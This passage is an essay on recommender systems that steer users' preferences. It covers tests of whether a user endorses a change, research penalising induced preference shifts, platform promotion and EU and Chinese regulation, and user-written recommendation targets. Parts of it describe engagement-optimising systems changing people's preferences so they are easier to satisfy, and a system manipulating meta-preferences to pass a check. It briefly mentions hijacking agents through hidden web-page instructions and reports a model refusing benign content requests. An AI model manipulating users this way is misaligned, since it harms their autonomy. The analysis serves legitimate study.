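Suppose a user rates documentaries 2 out of 10 and comedies 8. After some months of steering, her ratings have reversed. There are three obvious ways to ask whether she endorses the change:

- **Earlier approval:** would she have approved before the steering began?
- **Later approval:** does she approve now?
- **Unsteered approval:** would she approve if she had lived through the same months without being steered?

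To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that she watches ten films of one kind and that her tastes would not have changed without steering.

| | By the old ratings | By the reversed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ten documentaries | 20 | 80 |
| Ten comedies | 80 | 20 |

The steering left her 60 points worse off by her old ratings, so it fails the test of earlier approval. It also fails the test of unsteered approval, since the unsteered user still has the old ratings. It passes the test of later approval, because she now values the documentaries at 80 and would value the comedies at only 20.

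But leaving her alone also passes that test. The unsteered user values her ten comedies at 80 and would value ten documentaries at 20. She would approve of either outcome afterwards, by the same margin, so her later approval can't justify steering her or leaving her alone. Later disapproval is more informative, because if a user regrets the change even with her new tastes, the service has failed by the standard most favourable to it.

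Requiring people's earlier approval avoids this kind of circularity, but it also rules out any change they would have rejected at the start. Most adults like some foods, books and people that they would have rejected at fifteen. A user's starting tastes may also come from last year's feed, so they are not necessarily more authentic than later ones.

Unsteered approval allows for the fact that people change anyway. Suppose the user would by now have come to rate documentaries 6 and comedies 5 on her own. Her unsteered self would then value ten documentaries at 60 and ten comedies at 50, and would approve of the documentaries, although her earlier self would not. But nobody can ask the unsteered self. Researchers can leave a random group of similar users unsteered and measure how their ratings change, but they would learn the group's average, not what this particular woman would have come to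 like. Friends, advertisements and a rival app would also have influenced her unsteered self, so it isn't obvious why that self's approval should settle the question.

Comparing these ratings also requires two assumptions. The first is that an 8 from the old self and an 8 from the new self represent equal amounts of value, but someone who has learned a lot about documentaries may have become a harsher critic. The second is that approving of the films means approving of the change, but a person can love documentaries and resent the company that made her love them. A fair test would have to measure both kinds of approval.

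### Experiences that people can't judge in advance

The test of earlier approval works only if people know what they are approving. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that for some choices they can't know this. An experience can teach people what something is like in a way that no description could, and it can also change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that it's wonderful and that a human can't understand. You have never been a vampire, so you can't work out how good it would be for you, and your friends' enthusiasm may come from being vampires.

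In the numerical example, this would mean that the earlier self can't work out the figure of 80 and knows only that her later self will give it. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. A recommender could show users that question, but they would have to answer it themselves.

Few recommendations are transformative in Paul's sense. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) contrasts a new fast-food restaurant with a chronic illness. The restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, while the illness may change both. Most videos are more like the restaurant. A documentary that led someone to give up meat, and perhaps to quarrel with her family about it, might be closer to the illness.

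Recommenders have plenty of data about what similar people did next. Writers on transformative experience disagree about whether such evidence helps. Brown sides with the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks it reasonable for someone considering parenthood to find out how it went for people like her. Such evidence has a weakness when applied to steering, because it measures approval only after people have changed. A service might report that 90% of similar viewers were glad they had followed the path, but in the vampire example everyone who had become a vampire was glad too.

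### People who seek new values

Sometimes the earlier self wants to change. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes people who work toward values they don't yet have. A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. The music still bores her, and she can't fully say what is good about it, since only someone who already loved it could. But she dimly senses something in it worth loving, and this guides her as she practises listening. Callard thinks that big changes in values usually happen through long efforts like this, rather than through a single decision to become someone else.

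Suppose our user rates documentaries 2 but wants to become someone who rates them 8. By her current ratings, ten documentaries still total only 20, compared with 80 for ten comedies. Yet she has asked for the documentaries, and a service that kept showing her comedies would frustrate her. So earlier approval should depend on what she wants to become, not only on what she enjoys now. This also distinguishes aspiration from temptation, since a tempted viewer already values the film, while an aspiring viewer is still trying to learn to value it.

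Aspiration gives the best case for an influence path, because a learner needs small steps, but it also puts conditions on the service. The aspirant does much of the work herself, by paying attention, comparing films and noticing what she missed. If the planner makes every step effortless, she might develop the viewing habit without the understanding. Her aim may also change as she learns: she may start out wanting to love political documentaries and find that she loves quiet films about animals instead. A planner with a fixed target would steer her back to political documentaries, even though the change could be the first sign that she is judging for herself.

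A service could also create the aspiration. If it spent a month showing her admirable people who watch documentaries and then asked whether she would like to become like them, her yes would be less convincing. Some people who say they want to love serious films merely like the idea. The service could look for signs of effort, such as going back to a difficult film or searching for another by the same director, before treating a stated wish as an aspiration.

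### Staying in a safe region

Some computer scientists have tried to build limits on preference change into the recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe that a system rewarded for long-term engagement has an incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. They propose that designers predict the shifts a new recommender would cause before releasing it, and penalise it for shifts outside a region they consider safe.

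To predict how preferences will change, the researchers train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. At each step, the network estimates the user's current preferences, and a separate formula turns those preferences into a predicted choice. The designers have to supply this formula because the records don't include preferences. To estimate how a new recommender would change a user's preferences, the researchers let it make a suggestion, have the network simulate the user's response, add that response to the history and repeat.

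They use two sets of preferences as safe reference points. One is the set the user started with. The other is the set she would have developed if the service had shown her items at random, which they call her natural shift. They then ask how much better the items she watched look to her steered self than to her safe self:

```
distance = value of what she watched, by her steered preferences
         − value of the same items, by the safe preferences
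```

For the ten documentaries, this is 80 − 20 = 60. In training, the system maximises the sum of the items' values by her current, starting and natural preferences. If the three are weighted equally and her natural preferences match her old ratings, the documentaries score 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 and the comedies 80 + 80 + 80 = 240, so the system would leave her with her comedies.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users designed to behave more predictably, and so to engage more, when they had certain preferences. A system optimising for long-term engagement could therefore increase it by moving all users toward those preferences.

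| Value of what users watched | Short-term optimiser | Long-term optimiser | Long-term optimiser with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term optimiser got the most engagement from items that users would have considered worthless at the start. The penalty removed most of that problem but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would consider small. In a more realistic version, where the researchers trained the recommender on the network's simulated users, the penalty lowered engagement by about 14%.

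The penalised system also gave users items that suited their starting preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). A user whose tastes had changed might find the recommendations outdated.

The method assumes that a preference change is legitimate if it resembles either no change or the change that a random feed would cause. Carroll and colleagues admit that any list of safe shifts will leave out some harmless ones, which they accept for the sake of caution. Their ideal of a natural shift is how someone would change if she knew all the available content and had full control over her own development. A random feed is far from this ideal because what it shows depends on the catalogue. If a service stocks nine comedies for every documentary, a "natural" user will see mostly comedies. The method would also penalise steering a user towards documentaries just as heavily if she had asked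 for it as if she hadn't.

### Rewards that change with the user

Some of the same researchers later stopped looking for one safe region and instead compared answers to the question of whose preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) covers AI systems in general, including recommenders. In one hypothetical example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger.

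Their formal model gives a person a different reward function, or way of scoring events, for each state of mind she might be in. The system's actions can move her from one state to another. The designer must choose among the reward functions only if they favour different courses of action.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in whatever she began with |
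| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Rewards changing her if the new tastes are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Permits almost any change she ends up approving |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Can't help her improve on the course she would have taken anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, if they develop just as they would have without the system | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
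| Myopic reward | Hers at the next step only | Still favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which one |
| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every state of mind she could reach | Often permits only inaction |

The initial, final and natural-shift objectives closely match earlier, later and unsteered approval, respectively. Recommenders that learn to maximise long-term engagement are closest to the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this objective with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Judged by his preferences at the time, the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. He then becomes a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him. From the third step onward, the system has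 a net gain from converting him.

In the documentary example, suppose the user gives her first three documentaries 2 points each and later ones 9, while she always gives comedies 8. Steering her to documentaries loses 18 points over the first three films and gains one point on each film after that, so total reward is higher only from the twenty-second film onward. A system that plans only ten films ahead would not steer her. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that influence is worthwhile over a long enough horizon if the new preferences yield a higher average reward. Shortening the horizon is only a partial remedy, because clickbait earns its reward immediately and a system with a short horizon doesn't account for the trust it destroys later.

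Relying on the initial preferences can also lead to bad results. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even after he was miserable and had lost the ambition.

The last objective in the table, unambiguous desirability, requires every version of the person to like the system's behaviour at least as much as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The ten documentaries fail because the old self prefers comedies by 80 to 20. Ten funny documentaries that both selves would rate 9 would pass, since they would be worth 90 by either set of ratings, more than the comedies are worth by either. A real service could sometimes meet this strict standard. Where it can't, every self the person could become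 has a veto, including selves that only manipulation could produce. For example, if a system could lead Bob out of conspiracy theories, the self that believes in them could block the change.

Perhaps the most important result is that the mathematics can't identify which preference changes are legitimate, so a designer has to judge that on other grounds. Carroll and colleagues point out that retelling one of their examples with the same numbers can reverse our intuitions about it. The table of 20s and 80s stays the same whether the "documentaries" teach history or recruit for a cult. The model also gives people no direct way to say what they think of moving from one set of preferences to another.

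### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin think this missing information is what a recommender most needs. They criticise the 2022 penalty because some people welcome the changes that content causes in their preferences, and welcome changes can't be distinguished from unwelcome ones by measuring distance from a natural path. They propose learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences and are closely related to Frankfurt's second-order desires.

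| | She likes the content | She dislikes the content |
|---|---|---|
| She likes that about herself | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| She dislikes that about herself | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Kitchen disasters are a guilty pleasure for Ana but not for Ben. But people can be ashamed of a taste without wanting help to lose it. Ashton and Franklin therefore distinguish guilty pleasures from preferences about what one will want in future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on so much good food. People also have preferences about what changes them. Someone may be happy for a cookery course to cure her dislike of mushrooms but not for an advertiser to do it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, likewise separate preference change in general from permissible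 change and from manipulation.

A recommender could learn some of this by showing people what it has inferred about them. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a system that has inferred a love of 1970s musicals. The user can say whether that fits her broader preferences, and if it doesn't, the system can treat the viewing as an anomaly. For the user in the numerical example, the service could ask whether she would like to enjoy documentaries more, and whether she would mind if her feed brought that about. If she said she would like to and wouldn't mind, she would have welcomed the shift from 2 to 8 in advance.

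Judging preference changes by a person's meta-preferences comes closer to Frankfurt and Dworkin than any penalty does, because it covers both the desire and the process that changed it. It assumes that a change is legitimate if it fits those meta-preferences, and that they are stable enough to judge by. Ashton and Franklin note that a system required to obey meta-preferences could first try to change them so that they permitted everything else. For example, a service could show users flattering portraits of documentary lovers for a month before asking about their meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin don't know how easy such manipulation would be.

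Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that meta-preferences and similar repairs all depend on judgements from outside the theory of preferences, such as what counts as full information. A ranking of options doesn't include the reasons behind it, so it doesn't show whether someone has learned something or merely drifted. They suggest recording why people hold their values, and counting a new value as an improvement if the person herself sees it as correcting an error or omission in the old one. For example, the cooking viewer might have believed that every lamb dies unconscious until a film showed her otherwise. Her new attitude would then have a better claim to be progress than if she had copied it from a film star.

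Under this proposal, the viewer gives her reasons as well as her approval, which should make a change harder to fake. The proposal works best for errors of fact. A shepherd and a vegan could agree that the viewer had been wrong about how lambs die, but still disagree about whether someone who knows all the facts and keeps eating lamb has overlooked anything.

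## Who should set the target

Suppose the video service announces its target, uses only honest films, and finds that most viewers are glad afterwards. The cooking viewer may still ask who decided that she should watch slaughterhouse documentaries. A company, a government or the viewer herself could set the target. They differ in what they know about her, what they want, and who can stop them if they choose badly.

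### Companies

Platforms already promote particular items by hand. In January 2023, Forbes reported that TikTok employees pushed chosen videos into people's feeds until the videos reached a set number of views, a practice called "heating". According to an internal document, heated videos made up about 1–2% of daily views. Staff used heating to win over influencers and brands, and some broke the rules by heating their own videos or those of people close to them. The app didn't label heated videos. TikTok replied that it promoted some videos to make feeds more varied and to introduce celebrities and new creators, and that these made up about 0.002% of the videos in feeds. The two figures may be compatible, since a few heavily promoted videos can collect a lot of views.

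A month later, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had boosted Elon Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 after one of his posts about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. The same tools could just as easily promote a slaughterhouse documentary.

Companies have the best data on how users behave and can test a ranking on millions of people. But their motives are mixed at best, and outsiders struggle to check what they do. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) briefly describes an internal review that Bloomberg obtained about a TikTok safety feature. TikTok had used about 10% of its users as a control group, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. As with heating, the public learned of this from journalists.

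The argument that a company may set social aims because it owns the service gets weaker as the platform grows. Newspaper owners take political positions, and few people would object if a small website for vegan cooks promoted films against slaughter, because its readers know where it stands and can easily use another. Users of a huge general-purpose platform that doesn't disclose its target don't know what it is steering them toward. They also can't switch as easily, partly because leaving may mean losing friends and followers.

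Knowing what is good for viewers doesn't entitle a company to decide for them, even if it can point to good results. The company also holds most of the data that would show whether its campaign did any good, and a new owner could quickly reverse the target.

Companies have a better claim to set the target when nearly everyone accepts the aim. A platform hardly needs a mandate to demote scams, since few users want them. It can also openly promote its own products, as shops do. Changing people's moral attitudes requires more authority than either, and running a popular app doesn't give a company that authority.

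### States

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, require platforms to promote officially favoured values. Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", the Communist Party's phrase for uplifting content that supports its aims. Article 11 requires them to present content that fits mainstream values in prominent places, including home pages, trending searches and pop-up windows, and to set up ways for staff to intervene manually. The rules therefore provide for the kind of manual promotion that TikTok practised discreetly.

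The same rules give users some protection. Providers must publish the basic principles and purpose of their algorithms, let people switch off personalised recommendations, and let them choose or delete the tags used to profile them. They also may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Even when a user in China switches off personalised recommendations, the provider must still favour the approved values on the home page.

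Governments have some advantages in choosing a target. They can consider effects that no single viewer sees, such as emissions from livestock, and an elected government can claim to speak for the public. Competitive elections, independent courts and a free press also give people ways to challenge a bad choice. China has no competitive national elections and censors its press, and because the duty covers every provider, users who dislike the target can't escape it by changing apps.

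Even in a democracy, a government that steers voters' attitudes is influencing the people who are supposed to judge it. If it used every feed to make people approve of its farming policy, their approval would be poor evidence that the policy was good. Asking a steered viewer whether she is glad she changed raises much the same problem.

A state can set a public broadcaster's aims without dictating what its audience should conclude. The BBC's royal charter requires it to provide impartial news and reflect the United Kingdom's diverse communities, but leaves the choice of programmes to its editors. Ofcom, an outside regulator, oversees its performance, and the charter expires after a fixed period, so the public can debate its terms before the next one begins. A recommender with a similar mandate might make sure that the cooking viewer came across films about farming by both critics and farmers,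 but it should not try to make her disapprove of farming.

This is much easier to defend than the Chinese rule, because the mandate is public, applies to one service that people can ignore, and leaves viewers free to form any opinion. Editors still decide which views belong in a fair range, and ministers can pressure them through funding and senior appointments. Users should also know about the steering, since readers steered toward more varied news in an earlier experiment didn't notice the change.

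### What the law requires

The European Union's main law on recommenders is the *Digital Services Act* (2022). It covers online platforms that distribute material uploaded by users, with extra duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A streaming service that shows only films it has licensed would mostly fall outside it. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists the Act's articles on recommenders. The EU's AI Act separately bans some manipulative techniques.

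| Rule | What it requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Platforms, except small firms, must state in their terms the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them | A notice that few users read |
| Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from recommender design | The platform makes the first assessment itself |
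| Article 38 | Very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Promoting the same chosen videos to everyone |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Nobody may use certain manipulative AI techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Hidden steering that does no such harm |

Under Article 27, the platform must explain which criteria matter most in deciding what it suggests, and why they matter that much. If a campaign for farm films determined much of what viewers saw, the platform could hardly leave it out of the explanation. But if the campaign accounted for 1–2% of views, as heating reportedly did, the platform could argue that it wasn't one of the most important criteria.

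The right to a feed without profiling, which the European Parliament also lists among the law's main provisions, protects people against personalized steering. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. A planner has to profile the cooking viewer to adapt an influence path to her. If she chooses the unprofiled feed, the path should stop, but the service could still put the slaughterhouse documentary at the top of everyone's feed.

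Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour through subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if people make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

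The undisclosed six-week path to the documentary probably falls outside the ban. A court might find that hiding the plan was manipulative, but it would be hard to show that an accurate film about farming had impaired the viewer's decisions and done her significant harm. The ban would be much more likely to apply if a service used similar methods to lead people with eating disorders toward extreme diets. The law therefore prohibits much less than the philosophical definitions of manipulation cover.

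#### Enforcement in 2026

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. In February 2026, it issued preliminary findings against TikTok's addictive features, including infinite scroll, autoplay and its personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July, it made similar preliminary findings against Meta's Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

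The finding of 6 November covered in more detail how a recommender chooses videos. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials analysed about 20,000 videos and deliberately looked at ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. In their view, such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition.

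The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, stop relying on viewing time, and make its controls easier to reach, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it already gives users direct control. It can still reply before the Commission decides. The Commission could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about €1.8 billion based on the European Parliamentary Research Service's (2026) estimate of over €30 billion in turnover for 2025.

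These cases concern harm from following users' behaviour too closely, not targets that a company chose in advance. The remedy would still affect steering, because a platform that has to follow users' explicit wishes has less room to substitute its own. In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

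Regulators can also find out more than users can. Under the Digital Services Act, they can ask the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommenders, and the European Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, according to the law firm Freshfields. A platform would therefore find it much harder to hide its target from regulators than from users.

### Letting users write the target

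Until recently, users could express wishes only through fixed controls such as genre menus and "not interested" buttons. Language models let them write what they want in their own words. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, fit such requests into an ordinary ranker by adding one term to its score:

```
score = ordinary score + w × v(user, item, request)
```

Here v is the user's estimated satisfaction with an item, given what she asked for, and w is the weight placed on her request.

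Using a language model to judge every item for every request would be far too slow. Carroll and colleagues instead used a language model to judge films against made-up requests, producing 220,000 examples, then trained two smaller models to imitate its judgements. One converts a user and her request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each film. The dot product of the two lists approximates v. The service can compute the films' numbers in advance, so a new request needs only one new calculation. The method is therefore fast enough for candidate generation, where it can add films that the ordinary system would never have retrieved.

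Suppose the cooking viewer writes, "I'd like to understand where my meat comes from." In the earlier example, the ordinary ranker gave a recipe 2.9 and the slaughterhouse documentary 1.2. If v is 0.1 for the recipe and 0.9 for the documentary, the scores depend on w:

| | Recipe | Documentary | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 2.9 + 0.2 = 3.1 | 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0 | Recipe |
| w = 3 | 2.9 + 0.3 = 3.2 | 1.2 + 2.7 = 3.9 | Documentary |

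Platforms usually set weights by testing them on users, though Carroll and colleagues suggest that they could let users set this one. If the company keeps control and picks the weight that produces the most viewing, it may settle on 2. The viewer would then have written her own target and still see the recipe first. (In their experiments, the researchers combined two rankings rather than raw scores, because that worked better.)

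In a test of the system, 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, each spent eight minutes with only genre and decade filters and eight minutes with the filters plus written requests. Ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
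| Films they had already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Films they marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Participants didn't report significantly more effort, although they had to write. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests didn't reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate drop. The participants were also film enthusiasts looking for something to watch, whereas someone scrolling through videos on a bus may have no request in mind.

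#### Editable interests on Instagram

Meta has already deployed a related system on Instagram and Facebook, called CLEAR. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, who work at Meta, describe how it lets users edit a list of interests:

1. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests, such as "reality TV".
2. The system checks each proposal against her history and keeps it only if at least three past events support it.
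3. She sees some of the remaining interests and can remove them or add others, such as "painting".
4. Her edits override anything the system infers later, until she changes them.
5. The system searches for videos that match an added interest, raises their scores and may reserve a few top positions for them. It also tracks how many she has seen, so that one interest doesn't flood her feed.

When 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests, they judged about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had watched but weren't interested in. These errors are of the same kind as the one in Brown's example of the twelve-second video, but here users could see and correct them.

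Edits also changed what Instagram showed. Among users who watched more than ten videos after adding interests, the average user received a matching video that day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Many of these matches would have occurred anyway. In a randomised test, removing all the parts of the system that respond to additions lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points. The largest part of that drop, 13.7 points, came from no longer searching for matching videos, so a control that only reorders the existing feed would have much less effect.

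Removing interests is harder to assess. Unwanted interests reappeared 11.8% less often with an improved filter than with the existing one, but this figure doesn't show how often they still came back.

#### Measuring control

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tests whether recommenders follow written instructions. It covers a family of simple recommenders, but not CTRL-Rec or CLEAR. A language model writes a short profile of a user from her viewing history. The researchers then add a sentence such as "The user does not want to see Mystery movies" and compare the rankings of 100 films before and after. Half of the films fit the topic named in the added sentence.

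One measure of steering is the chance that a randomly chosen film on a topic ranks above a randomly chosen film that isn't. A score of 1 means every film on the topic comes first, and a random order would give 0.5. If a user asks for fewer mysteries and the score for mysteries falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the ranking has changed as she asked, but she would hardly notice.

The researchers tried 94 topics, of which 19 were genres and 75 came from content warnings, with ten users for each.

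| | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Genres | +0.110 | −0.065 |
| Content warnings | +0.032 | −0.017 |
| Content warnings, with each film labelled | +0.121 | −0.172 |

Scores for most topics moved slightly in the right direction. Requests to avoid films in which the dog dies changed the score by only 0.001. The last row suggests that the system often failed because it lacked information about which films contained the unwanted material. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might have more of this information. To honour such requests, a service should still label its films, whatever model it uses.

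When users asked for less of a topic, one ranking method raised the score of films about it by 0.047. The method compared the user's profile with film descriptions by overall similarity, so a sentence rejecting a topic brought the profile closer to films about it. A viewer who wrote "no slaughterhouse films" might have received more of them.

The benchmark covers only requests about topics and doesn't follow users over time. It can't test a request for "more intellectually stimulating recommendations" or a request not to encourage someone to watch more than two films a week. These may be the most important requests for autonomy, since they concern what kind of viewer someone wants to be.

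### An agent that works for the user

A platform that offers controls still owns the recommender. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) propose giving people their own recommenders, run by language models that act for them, much like Schuster and Lazar's attention guardians. They argue that ordinary recommenders learn from the recorded behaviour of huge numbers of people, which requires mass surveillance and gives the largest platforms an advantage, because more users produce more data and better recommendations. They also argue that this method treats impulses as considered preferences and makes people worse at directing their own attention.

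A language model can read a post or describe a video, so Lazar and colleagues infer that it could recommend well without behavioural data from millions of people. A small company or an individual could then run one and use it to combine material from several platforms into one feed. Earlier plans to let outside companies rank platforms' feeds have largely stalled, they say, because the platforms won't share their data. A recommender that doesn't need that data would avoid this problem.

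The systems built so far support only part of this argument, since neither CTRL-Rec nor CLEAR shows that a recommender can do without behavioural data. CTRL-Rec keeps its engagement term because users state only a small part of what they like, and CLEAR relies heavily on people's histories.

*AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) gives better evidence that users can get some control without a platform's help. Sato's agent starts from the list of related items on a page, opens the most promising ones in the background to see what the platform recommends there, and repeats this eight times. It then picks ten items that fit the user's instructions. When 100 users' agents had to find five older films and five newer ones, they succeeded 68% of the time, whereas the provider's own list never met the target. When the target was a balance of cheap and expensive household products, the agents succeeded 64%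 of the time and the provider's list 16%.

Sato built the provider's recommender from public datasets, and a real platform might block such an agent. The agent also depends on the platform's links, so it can't take the cooking viewer from lamb recipes to farming if no chain of eight recommendations connects them.

Lazar and colleagues admit that agents also bring risks. Hackers could take one over by hiding instructions in a web page. Platforms will probably resist agents or offer versions that preserve their own power. An agent supplied by a large technology company could influence its users more closely than any feed does, and they would have to ask who set the agent's targets. People might also lose the shared side of social media if agents did most of the browsing. Lazar and colleagues reply that none of these problems is clearly fatal and that only full prototypes can settle the matter.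 That is a good reason to build prototypes, but it doesn't yet show that agents would serve people better.

### Limits of users' control

User control does little for people who don't use it, so somebody still has to choose a default for them. Carroll and colleagues cite research that existing controls are rarely used and often ineffective. Each problem may make the other worse. According to the Commission, tapping "not interested" on TikTok stops working after a while, and people have little reason to keep pressing a button that does nothing. Better controls might attract more users, but Lazar and colleagues concede that there is no easy way to avoid burdening people who prefer a feed that needs no effort. CLEAR's results on added interests come from people who added some, so they don't show how many people would add any.

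People's stated wishes can also differ from what they watch. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable posts. When asked to assemble a news feed for an imaginary person, they made one they considered better and more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. They valued accuracy and diversity, but also kept some posts because the person would find them entertaining or relevant.

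The researchers left out volunteers who showed no such gap, so the study doesn't measure how common the gap is. Participants also chose for an imaginary person, so their choices show what they approve of, which may not be what they would watch when tired.

CLEAR found that Instagram users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched interests they had declared, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. People may declare interests that they admire more than they enjoy, or the ordinary ranker may be better at finding videos that hold attention. Either way, a company that cares about viewing time has a reason to give stated interests less weight. It would do better to tell users about this gap and ask whether it should follow their stated interests or their viewing habits.

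Designers also still decide what users can ask for. CLEAR shows people only some of the interests it has inferred, and requiring three supporting events removes some correct interests along with the errors. The same policy filters apply to interests that users type in, so Meta can refuse a request. The language model in SteerEval also often refused or misread requests, especially those for more films involving prejudice, graphic imagery or certain mental health topics. The researchers dropped 53 of their 128 content warnings for this reason. A viewer who sincerely wanted to see how lambs die might get the same refusals.

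These limits would matter less if designers published what users can't ask for, let users set how much weight their requests get, and recorded whether the feed matched those requests. Outside researchers could then check the records. Users would still choose from the service's catalogue, but they could see the limits of their control.

A user's own target may also leave out what she owes to others. If the cooking viewer writes "nothing about farm animals", a recommender that follows this instruction will help her avoid the subject for years. She may be doing wrong under Schuster and Lazar's account of duties of attention. Lazar and colleagues would allow agents to consider risks to society as well as users' wishes, but somebody would have to set limits on those wishes, and users who disagreed would again be subject to someone else's choices.

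Her refusal doesn't give a company or a ministry the right to plan her viewing. If the public thinks she owes animals more, it can instead regulate farms or require labels on meat. Such laws would protect animals whether or not she ever watched the film.
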